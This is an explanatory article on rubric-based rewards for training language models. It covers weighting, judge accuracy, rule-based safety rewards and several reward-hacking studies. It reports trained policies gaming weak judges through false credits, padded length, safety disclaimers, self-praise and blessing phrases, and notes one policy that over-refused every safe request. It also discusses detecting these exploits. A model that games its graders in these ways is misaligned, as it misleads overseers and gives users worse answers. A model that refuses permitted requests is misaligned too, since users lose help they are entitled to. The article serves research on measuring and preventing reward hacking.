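Each criterion has to state the facts a judge needs to apply it. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in its instructions to the rubric-writing model. "Mentions the capital city of Canada" is a bad criterion because the judge has to know the capital, and adding that the capital is Ottawa fixes it. This rule lets a small judge grade expert answers, but a mistake by the rubric's author directly affects the reward.

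The bicarbonate rubric has seven criteria. These are five of them, slightly shortened:

| Criterion | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula (base deficit × body weight × 0.3) | Essential | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 5 |
| Explains that a partial correction avoids complications | Important | 4 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | Important | 3 |
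| Does not mention the risks of rapid overcorrection | Pitfall | −1 |

### Weights, penalties and verdicts

The model that writes the criteria usually sets the weights too. Gunjal and colleagues prompted it to use 5 for essential criteria, 3 or 4 for important ones, 1 or 2 for optional ones, and −1 or −2 for pitfalls, which describe common mistakes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 3. Neither group fitted the weights to data, so they reflect only how one model rated the importance of each criterion.

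The importance weights in a rubric may not matter much. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on several versions of the same rubrics and tested them on 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts. Policies trained on the full rubrics scored 37.2%. Dropping the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%, and dropping the pitfalls left it at 37.2%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%, so a rubric's breadth seems to matter more than its weights.

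The judge then reads the conversation, the answer and a criterion, and returns a verdict. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a project led by the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, published its judge's instructions in full. The judge writes a short explanation and then "true" or "false". The answer must satisfy every part of a criterion, but items listed after "such as" are only examples. For a penalty, the judge reports whether the fault is present, so an answer without the fault gets "false".

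That last instruction is easy to get wrong because the pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric is a negative statement with a negative weight, so the judge has to answer "false" when the response includes the warning. Li and colleagues found that adding penalty criteria to their rubrics lowered the trained policy's HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2. They attributed the drop to the judge's low accuracy on such criteria and kept only positive ones.

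A program can check criteria such as a word count or a required format without a judge. A judge can return either a yes-or-no verdict or a probability that the answer meets the criterion, and *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes both options. Judges make errors, and in *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) found that results varied substantially when they changed only the judge.

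### Computing the reward

With vⱼ equal to 1 if answer y to prompt x meets criterion j and 0 if it does not, the standard rubric reward is a normalized weighted sum:

reward(x, y) = Σⱼ wⱼ vⱼ(x, y) / Σⱼ wⱼ

Negative weights cause a small problem here. The five weights above add up to 16, but an answer that meets every positive criterion and avoids the pitfall earns 17 points, for a reward of 1.06. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, an open-source toolkit for rubric scoring, divide by the positive weights only and cut off anything below 0 or above 1:

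reward(x, y) = clip( Σⱼ wⱼ vⱼ(x, y) / Σ₍wⱼ>0₎ wⱼ )

Suppose answer A applies the formula to the patient's correct values, recommends giving all 780 mEq at once and includes no warning. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains the danger of going faster, but shows no calculation and ignores the blood values.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct dose | 5 | 0 | 1 |
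| Reason for partial correction | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Patient's values | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| No mention of the risks (penalty) | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 7 | 9 |
| Reward (total / 17) | | 0.41 | 0.53 |

B correctly scores higher than A, but A still gets 0.41 even though it could seriously hurt the patient. An answer that met every criterion except recommending the correct dose would score 12 points, or 0.71, well above B. The formula doesn't limit this compensation between criteria. Labelling a criterion "essential" increases its weight, but an answer can still fail it and make up the points on others.

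Dividing by 17 has no effect on training under GRPO, because all answers in a group share the same rubric and any fixed divisor cancels when GRPO computes their advantages. Likewise, taking away one point for omitting a warning is equivalent to giving one point for including it, as long as no reward hits the cut-off and the judge is equally accurate on both wordings.

The size of the weights matters. When Gunjal and colleagues scored criteria separately in training, they rewrote pitfalls in positive form and replaced the numeric weights with a fixed weight for each category: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls. With these weights, the warning about overcorrection is worth nine-tenths as much as an essential criterion, up from a fifth. Answer A's score falls slightly to 0.40 and B's rises to 0.60.

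### Rule-Based Rewards

The direct ancestor of this method is a safety project at OpenAI. DeepMind's Sparrow had relied on people to label rule violations, and Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, handed that job to a language model. They broke a policy on unsafe requests into short statements about an answer, such as that it contains a brief apology, or that it criticises the user's morals. The judge's probabilities for the words "yes" and "no" gave an estimate φᵢ of how likely each statement was to be true. The team added a weighted sum of these estimates to the score of a reward model trained on helpfulness alone:

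total reward = helpfulness score + Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ

They fitted the weights instead of choosing them. For each of about 6,700 prompts, they generated four answers whose ranking they knew. If the policy should refuse the request, the four were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the forbidden content. They then adjusted the weights until, as far as possible, each better answer outscored each worse one by at least a point. This took a couple of minutes on a laptop because there were only about 20 weights for each type of response. People labelled only 518 answers, which the team used to tune the judge's instructions.

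Researchers on the team then graded answers from three policies without knowing which policy had written which:

| Safety training | No disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness data only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human comparisons | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, and it makes the policy with no safety training look better than it is. On 790 unsafe prompts from real users, that policy avoided disallowed content 69% of the time, compared with 96% for the policy trained with rule-based rewards and 99.8% for the one trained with human comparisons. The rule-based policy was slightly less safe than the one trained with human comparisons, but it avoided most of that policy's needless refusals.

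Part of the human-data policy's trouble was that its comparisons contained too few cases in which a refusal lost to another answer. As a result, in its first training run it refused every safe request in the test, and the team had to repair the dataset. With rules, a developer can generate the missing kind of answer and refit the weights. But the rules were the same for every prompt that called for the same type of response, and they only supplemented an ordinary reward model. Later systems generate a new rubric for each prompt and use it as the whole reward.

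### What Rubrics as Rewards found

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per prompt and using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In their baseline, the same judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Their best rubric method improved on the baseline's scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of four generic criteria, such as being concise and free of factual errors, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. *RubricRAG* (2026) similarly found that physicians' rubrics for the specific question were better than generic ones at identifying the good answer.

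The comparison with the plain 1-to-10 rating overstates what the rubric contributes, because the rubric's author had seen a reference answer and the baseline judge had not. A further experiment on HealthBench data separates the two:

| Reward | Without reference answer | With reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, machine-written rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

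The judge saw the reference answer in the top row, and only the rubric's author saw it in the bottom row. A rubric or a reference answer alone adds about eight points, and the two together add twelve, so a rubric adds about four points if a developer already has reference answers. Physician-written rubrics gave 34.8%, so the machine-written ones were about as good when their author could work from an expert's answer.

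GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded the HealthBench answers in the main comparison, so some of the HealthBench gain may come from the policy learning to write answers that this judge scores highly. The GPQA-Diamond gain doesn't have this problem, and it is much smaller.

### One verdict per criterion or one score for the whole rubric

Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of scoring answers with the same rubrics. In separate scoring, the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion, and the weighted sum above combines the verdicts. In whole-rubric scoring, the judge reads all the criteria with their importance labels and returns a single rating from 1 to 10. Whole-rubric scoring gave the strongest results overall. Gunjal and colleagues described fixed weighted sums as more controllable and easier to interpret, but potentially brittle and hard to tune.

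This goes against the usual advice on measurement. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend calling the judge separately for each criterion because judges that consider several qualities at once tend to blur them together, much as human raters do. Separate verdicts also show which criteria the judge applies unreliably and which the policy keeps failing.

Both positions can be right. Training needs only a good ranking of answers to the same prompt, and a judge that reads the whole rubric can apply a rule that no weighted sum expresses. For example, it could give answer A a 2 out of 10 because the dose is dangerous, whatever else the answer gets right. It can also consider faults the rubric doesn't list. But nobody knows which rule it applied, or whether it applied the same one to the next answer. The comparison tested only one set of hand-picked weights, so it's weak evidence against separate scoring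 in general.

Scoring each criterion in a separate call also requires more calls. With 7.5 criteria and 16 answers per prompt, it takes about 120 calls per prompt, compared with 16 for scoring the whole rubric at once. Several systems therefore compromise between the two. Zhang, Wang and colleagues showed the judge the whole rubric once and had it return a yes or no for every criterion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also tried this, but kept separate calls as its main method to avoid halo effects. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) put at most four criteria in each call.

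Whole-rubric scoring also seems to help weak judges. With Qwen-7B-Instruct as the training judge, adding rubrics raised the policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7%. The gain was 2.6 points with GPT-4o-mini and under one point with the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. These gains are too uneven to support a rule about judge size, but rubrics did not lower the policy's score with any judge.

### Machine-written rubrics at scale

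RubricHub has about 110,000 prompts with rubrics, covering medicine, science, instruction following, writing and chat. Its medical and writing rubrics average more than 30 criteria. Li and colleagues built the rubrics in stages and trained Qwen3-14B on the rubrics from each stage to measure what it added. Rubrics that a single model wrote from the prompt gave a HealthBench score of 60.9. Showing the model a reference answer and a list of principles for good rubrics raised the score to 63.8, and merging rubrics from several models raised it to 65.0. In the last stage, a model compared two of the best available answers and wrote harder criteria that could tell them apart, which raised the score to 66.2. For example, a check that code is correct might become a check that it handles a certain edge case efficiently.

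In the most informative test, Li and colleagues kept the questions from *Rubrics as Rewards*, replaced the rubrics with their own and trained the same model. Its HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1, a far larger effect than any single stage had. Ordinary fine-tuning on high-scoring answers, followed by training on the full dataset, raised the score to 69.3, above the 67.2 that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.

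That last comparison is weak evidence of general ability. HealthBench itself grades answers against checklists, so training a policy to satisfy medical checklists prepares it for that kind of test. On GPQA-Diamond, the same recipe scored 58.5, compared with 85.7 for GPT-5.

Longer rubrics aren't always more informative. *OpenRubrics* (2026) generates criteria by comparing an answer people preferred with one they rejected, and most prompts in its dataset have at least seven. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) deleted some of these criteria at random and retrained a reward model on the rest. Accuracy changed by at most 0.42 points from 95.65%. Redundant criteria also count the same thing twice in a weighted sum, as HelpSteer2's helpfulness and correctness scores do.

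### Telling excellent answers from very good ones

Whether rubrics resist overoptimization is the subject of *Chasing the Tail*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. Zhang, Wang and colleagues started from theory. Under the standard objective with KL penalty β, the ideal trained policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is its reward. Assume that the rewards of the original policy's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let g(u) be the true quality of the answers that get reward u. The trained policy's average quality is then:

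average quality = ∫₀¹ g(u) e^(u/β) du / ( β (e^(1/β) − 1) )

The exponential puts almost all the weight on the answers with the highest rewards. With β = 0.1, the top tenth of answers gets 63% of the probability, and the bottom half gets less than 1%. Confusing an excellent answer with a very good one therefore does far more harm than confusing a terrible answer with a bad one, which has almost no effect. When the team reversed the order of the top answers in their calculations, quality held up while the policy stayed near its starting point, then collapsed as the policy moved further away, much like the curves that Gao and colleagues measured. Ranking only the top 10% correctly was enough to come close to the best possible result at moderate KL.

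The calculations behind that last result only cover cases where the misgraded answers stay below the correctly ranked ones. Reward hacking often moves a bad answer to the top, so a reward model has to keep bad answers out of the top group as well as rank the good ones.

One weakness of rubrics is that good answers can get the same score. For one of the team's medical prompts, about a girl with a blood clot behind the eye, two strong answers both scored 18 out of 20 on the original rubric. GPT-4.1 then compared the answers and revised the rubric, adding criteria that included a call for urgent imaging. On the revised rubric, the answers scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

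The full method repeats this step, each time scoring a pool of answers with the current rubric and using the best two for the next revision. The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on 5,000 medical prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained policy's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, the post-trained version of the same model. For comparison, the team trained ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models on GPT-4.1's preferences.

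| Reward used in training | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, answers from the base model | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Bradley-Terry, answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Bradley-Terry, both sets of answers | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubric revised on one pair from a weaker model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) | 22.4% | 0.291 |
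| Rubric revised on one pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Rubric revised on four pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Rubric revised on four pairs from 16 leading models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

A rubric written from the prompt alone did no better than an ordinary reward model. The advantage came from revising the rubric using strong answers. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and decided the win rates, so the win rates alone could reflect its preferences, but the advantage is fairly convincing because it also appears on HealthBench. The Bradley-Terry model got worse when it was trained only on Gemini's answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suspect that such a model learns superficial features of a stronger model's writing, which have little effect on scores based on a list of medical requirements.

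They checked the theory by testing how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two answers was better. On pairs from the stronger Qwen3-8B, agreement rose from 40.3% with the original rubrics to 49.2% after four revisions using Gemini 2.5 Pro answers. On pairs from the base model, it rose only from 66.2% to 68.9%. Ties counted as errors, which is how a rubric can score below 50%, but even the best rubrics failed to pick the better of two strong answers about half the time. Rubrics revised using answers from 16 models agreed slightly less often on strong pairs (47.9%) but still trained the better policy, so accuracy on strong pairs can't fully explain why some rubrics train better policies.

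To study overoptimization, the team trained models for much longer in medicine and finance. With the original rubrics, or rubrics revised on a single pair, win rates and benchmark scores peaked early and then fell quickly. With rubrics revised repeatedly on varied strong answers, these scores declined only late in training. Better rubrics therefore delayed overoptimization but did not prevent it. These runs compared rubrics only with other rubrics, so they don't show that rubrics resist overoptimization longer than a Bradley-Terry model does.

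## Criteria that are misjudged or missing

A rubric reward can go wrong before any formula combines the verdicts on its criteria. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something that matters, in which case even a perfect judge would reward the wrong answer. Both faults raise the reward during training, so they look like success. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a Scale AI study, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) told the two faults apart by grading the same answers in several ways.

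### Judges that credit unmet criteria

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, about 19,800 science prompts, with rubrics from RubricHub. They trained twice in each domain, changing only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used, and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI that costs much more to run. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the policies' answers against the same rubrics. The panel had no influence on training, so any gap between its score and the training reward comes from the judges alone.

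On answers from the untrained policy, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both domains. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its errors were too generous. It wrongly credited 10% of the medical criteria and 20% of the science criteria, compared with about 5% for the strong judge.

To see what the policy was learning, the team looked at 300 test prompts every 25 training steps and picked out the criteria that the training judge had only just begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel models rejected:

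exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the judge begins to credit criteria with weights 5, 4, 3 and 3, and the whole panel rejects the 4 and one of the 3s, the rate is (4 + 3)/15, or 47%. A criterion doesn't count toward the rate if even one panel member accepts it, so the rate tends to underestimate the problem.

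With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on medical prompts with the weak judge, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The rate can start high even if the policy hasn't learned to fool the judge within 25 steps, because a criterion that has just flipped from rejected to credited is often a borderline case, where judges make most of their mistakes. Such flips also make up more of the new credits when a policy stops improving, so the rate can rise without the policy finding a new way to fool the judge. But random flips go both ways and would leave the total reward unchanged. In these runs, the weak judge's reward kept rising to the end of training, while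 the panel's score for the medical policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36.

HealthBench scores, graded by GPT-4.1, showed the same pattern as the panel's. The medical policy trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. The weak-judge policy still finished well above its starting score, but it lost about a fifth of its gain while its reward was still rising.

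The panel also makes mistakes. The team compared its verdicts with pass-or-fail labels from medical and science experts, using the macro-F1 score, which averages performance on passes and on failures (100 is perfect). The panel's unanimous verdicts and the strong judge each scored about 80 in both domains, while the weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The weak judge was four to six points worse on ordinary answers, yet in training it gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one. Training pushes the model toward answers that exploit the judge's mistakes, so accuracy measured beforehand understates how much those mistakes will matter.

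The four training runs produced 53,447 false credits. GPT-5.4 described why the judge had failed in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three kinds of error, which were about equally common. The examples here illustrate each kind using the bicarbonate rubric from the previous section.

| Kind of error | Share | What the judge would credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | An answer that uses the patient's weight correctly but ignores the blood values |
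| Treats something implied as stated | 34.6% | An answer that recommends a partial correction and never explains why |
| Matches the topic and not the exact claim | 29.4% | An answer that says to give bicarbonate cautiously, without the dose of 150 mEq |

In one case, the criterion required at least three items with an explanation of each, and the judge accepted several relevant examples without explanations. Like RubricHub's judge, these judges were told to require every part of a criterion, so such errors broke an explicit instruction. Both judges made almost the same mix of errors, and the mix hardly changed during training, so the strong judge seems to have the same weaknesses as the other but show them less often. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a related failure, "Vacuous Credit", in which a judge gives a high score to empty assurances or generic safety advice that contain none of the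 required content.

### Judges that react to the numbers on a scale

Whole-rubric scoring, which uses ratings from 1 to 10, adds another source of error. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges follow the descriptions on a rating scale or are swayed by the numbers attached to them. The researchers kept the wording but reversed the numbers, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", then converted the results back. A judge that follows the descriptions should give the same grade either way.

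Judges also disagree with themselves when they grade the same answer twice, so the team subtracted that noise:

deficit = agreement between two runs with the normal scale − agreement between the normal and reversed scales

On SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings, GPT-4o-mini repeated its grade 90% of the time but matched it only 65% of the time after the reversal, a deficit of 25 points. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86% and 82%. The deficit was above zero in 34 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks. It tended to be smallest on criteria the judge could check against a source text, such as whether a summary agrees with the article, and larger on open-ended criteria such as coherence.

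Averaging the normal and reversed grades brought judges closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons, but the gains were small (at most 0.04 in rank correlation) and the method doubles the number of judge calls. A bias that shifted every answer's grade equally would cancel under GRPO, so the audit matters for training to the extent that the shift differs between answers to the same prompt. The audit didn't measure that difference directly, and it didn't cover yes-or-no verdicts.

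### Rubrics that leave something out

Mahmoud and colleagues then asked whether accurate judging is enough. They compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the untrained model on 500 prompts. The three panel models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they graded with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they compared the answers without it.

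The judges also rated both models from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly checked what an answer contained. The team sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a particular fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Only 8.6% went to things it should avoid, such as false statements. A rubric's author can list the facts an answer needs, but not every way it might mislead or ramble. During training, the share of criteria the policy met in the first group rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on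 the second fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to any answer, rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Average length nearly tripled, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

The rubric-free comparison is also biased, because it penalizes the number of errors rather than the error rate. Judges were told to count false claims and to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness also depended on the number of errors, with five or more earning the lowest grade. A policy that writes longer answers with the same error rate therefore scores worse, which may explain most of the decline here. As answers to a given prompt met more of the "contains" criteria, the number of false claims rose (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were false didn't (−0.01). The decline is real, since a patient who reads the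 longer answer still sees more false statements, but it doesn't show that the policy lost medical knowledge.

The overall rating fell much less on HealthBench prompts, from 4.64 to 4.41. This is better explained by length, since answers to these prompts also grew less, to about 3,400 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that HealthBench's own rubrics are more balanced, with 22.5% of the weight on things to avoid, but those rubrics were not used to train the policy or to produce the rubric-free ratings.

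The study did not test whether rebalancing the rubrics would restore quality, and each training run used a single random seed. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives a competing explanation, that high scores on easy criteria can make up for low scores on critical ones in the weighted sum.

### What theory predicts about omitted attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021; first presented at NeurIPS 2020), which predates the rubric literature, proves a theorem about what optimization does to qualities that the reward leaves out. It models a person who cares about L attributes of the world and gives a machine a proxy reward that covers only some of them. The person's true utility rises whenever any attribute rises. The attributes share a limited resource, so past some point one can rise only if another falls. Each attribute has a lowest possible value,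 and the machine keeps optimizing until the proxy is as high as it can get.

Under these assumptions, if the process settles anywhere, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. To see why, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The machine could lower it a little and spend the freed resource on an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the process could not have settled.

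Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a system that recommends content. The person cares about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the limited resource requires that their squares add up to at most 100. The proxy covers only the first two. If the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) and shifts resources evenly, it passes through these states:

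| State | Proxy (first two) | True utility (all four) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Utility rises to its best possible value, falls back to where it started, and ends below its starting point. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall, but here the proxy has no errors about the attributes it covers. The last step has the worst trade-off, raising the proxy by 0.14 and lowering utility by 1.86.

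The damage in this example is limited because the attributes stop at zero. The paper's main theorem gives conditions under which it has no limit. Roughly, if pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, then for any level of utility, however bad, the machine ends at or below that level provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The example's constraint doesn't meet this condition, because squares increase again below zero, but eᵐ + eᵒ ≤ 10 does, where m is the measured attribute, o is the omitted one and utility is m + o. Splitting the resource equally gives a utility of 3.2. If o can fall to −5, the proxy's optimum has a utility of −2.7. If o can fall to −50, the utility is −47.7, though the proxy is less than 0.001 higher than at −5.

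Language model training meets some of these assumptions. Rubrics omit attributes, and some attributes compete. Answers have limited length (at most 2,000 tokens, or pieces of words, in Mahmoud and colleagues' study), readers have limited attention, and completeness works directly against conciseness. But accuracy and completeness don't have to compete, because a policy that learns more medicine can improve on both, and helpfulness and correctness were very strongly correlated in the HelpSteer2 ratings. More of an attribute also isn't always better, since a one-word answer to a medical question is very concise but useless.

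Of the theorem's assumptions, the one that training meets least is that optimization runs to the end. GRPO runs stop after some hundreds of steps and usually include a KL penalty, and the policy in the 500-prompt comparison still met only 43% of its rubrics by weight when training stopped. The theorem explains why conciseness would collapse, but it is little help in predicting how far a given run will go. Two NeurIPS reviewers of the paper (2020) raised similar doubts. One wrote that the setting is "too restricted to apply directly to any real RL problem", and the other objected that the model assumes a machine able to take arbitrary actions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) explicitly accounts for optimization strength. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes an incompletely specified reward causes a catastrophe, but if its capabilities are limited enough,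 some incomplete reward still leaves people better off than they are now.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that changing the proxy along the way can help. At each point, the person should reward the attributes that yield the most utility per unit of resource. At (1, 1, 7, 7) those are the first two, so the person should start with the incomplete proxy. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four yield the same, and the person should stop or choose again. A reviewer noted that finding these attributes requires knowing the true utility function. Still, the result suggests that a developer should revise a rubric as the policy changes instead of trying to write a complete one at the start.

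### Stronger judges and earlier stopping

Replacing the judge had the largest measured effect on false credits. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the strong judge cut them to about a seventh. It also reduced the drop in overall rubric-free quality, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even in science, though, the trained policy beat its untrained version in only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons, so replacing the judge does not fix all of the loss.

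A developer who can't afford a better judge can at least stop training near the point where the panel's score peaks. The team proposed a signal for this that needs no judge. They put the rubric into the policy's own prompt, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely the same policy was to write those answers without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to do unprompted what the rubric asks. Across the four runs, the signal's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the signal peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. The training judge's reward couldn't show when to stop, because it kept rising until the end of training or very close to it.

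### Rubric Dropout

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), also mainly from Scale AI, keeps the cheap judge and changes the reward. At each training step, the method leaves out a random share of each rubric's criteria, always keeping at least three. The judge grades all 16 answers to a prompt on the same shortened rubric, so GRPO can still compare them. This is meant to stop the policy from relying on a trick, such as opening every answer with a tidy list, by repeatedly removing the criterion that rewards it.

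They trained Qwen3 models on RubricHub's medical and science prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested the policies on HealthBench's hard questions and on ResearchQA, where the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers. Without dropout, Sonnet's score for the 8-billion-parameter medical policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers rose to 72%. In science, Sonnet's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

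The table shows the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600, after the decline had set in:

| Policy size | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 30% | Medicine, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

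The gains in science are convincing, but those in medicine are about the size of the variation between runs. Although almost every configuration was run only once, the team trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with 50% dropout. One run scored 26.2 and the other 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout.

Peak scores hardly differed with and without dropout, so a developer who stopped training at the right moment would gain little from it. Dropout slowed the later decline but didn't stop it. In science, the largest policy fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout and 21.5 without. A possible explanation is that, before GRPO rescales the rewards, dropping a share f of the criteria multiplies each answer's average advantage by (1 − f), which doesn't change which answers win on average. It only adds noise, with a variance of f(1 − f) times the sum of the squared contributions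 from each criterion. With half the criteria dropped, the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points for an answer whose 4-point lead comes from a single criterion, and 1 point for an answer that leads by a point on each of four criteria. Training therefore makes slower progress on single-criterion tricks, but they still raise the reward. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

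Rubrics often state one requirement several times, which weakens the method. If three criteria are nearly identical and each has a 50% chance of deletion, all three are deleted only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and deletes the whole group at once. It raised the stronger judge's score by 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout. The largest gain again depends on which runs are compared, because Block Dropout scored lower in the earlier pair of 4-billion-parameter medical runs (25.1 against 26.2). Deleting 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than deleting none, and so did a method that gave more weight to the criteria on which the answers in a group differed most.

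Dropout can't add a criterion that is missing from the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that methods applied during training share this limitation, and instead repairs the rubrics before training begins.

### Judges with a planted bias

In ordinary training nobody knows exactly which bias a policy is exploiting or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL in which they know both. One judge scores the answer against the rubric as usual. Another checks for a single irrelevant feature and adds a bonus if it finds one:

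reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The four features were particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and praise of the answer within the answer. The team trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on instruction-following prompts and on HealthBench, for eight runs in total. In six runs, the policy found the bonus and exploited it, while its rubric score levelled off or fell. In the other two, which used blessings in instruction following and the special format in health, the feature may have been too rare in the policy's answers for it to discover.

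Policies began exploiting some biases much sooner than others. In health, they began exploiting blessings around step 68 and self-praise around step 460. They tended to pick up first the features that appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones early in training, which makes sense because training was already reinforcing those features. Biases that go along with quality are also the hardest for developers to notice.

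The biases also lowered the policy's score on HealthBench. The untrained model scored 42.8, and training with no planted bias raised this to 47.4. The policy scored 44.4 when trained with the bonus for particular words, 43.2 with the one for blessings, and 36.1 with the one for self-praise, which is below the untrained model. A bonus worth half of the maximum rubric score is large, and real judges have many smaller biases at once, so these figures show the possible effect of a judge's bias more than its typical effect.

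CHERRL can also test methods for detecting exploits, because the starting point of each one is known. The team built an agent that reads the training logs, without access to the planted bonus, and compares early answers with late ones. In the six runs where exploitation occurred, its estimates of the starting step were off by a total of 120 steps, 82 of them from one run. General-purpose coding agents were off by 198 to 420 steps. Monitors that looked at each step in isolation missed three of the six runs, because a blessing or a boast looks harmless unless it is compared with the policy's earlier answers, which didn't contain them.

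## Rules for turning several scores into one

Even with a perfect judge and a complete rubric, the developer has to combine several scores into a single number for training, and reasonable rules for combining them reward different answers.

Suppose a user asks how thieves steal cars with keyless entry. Answer A gives the full method, including the equipment. Answer B explains in general terms that thieves relay the signal from a key inside the house, and says how owners can prevent it. Answer C declines to discuss methods and recommends a pouch that blocks the key's signal. The first two rows of the table show each answer's helpfulness and safety scores, between 0 and 1, and the other rows show the combined scores.

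| Score or rule | A | B | C | Winner |
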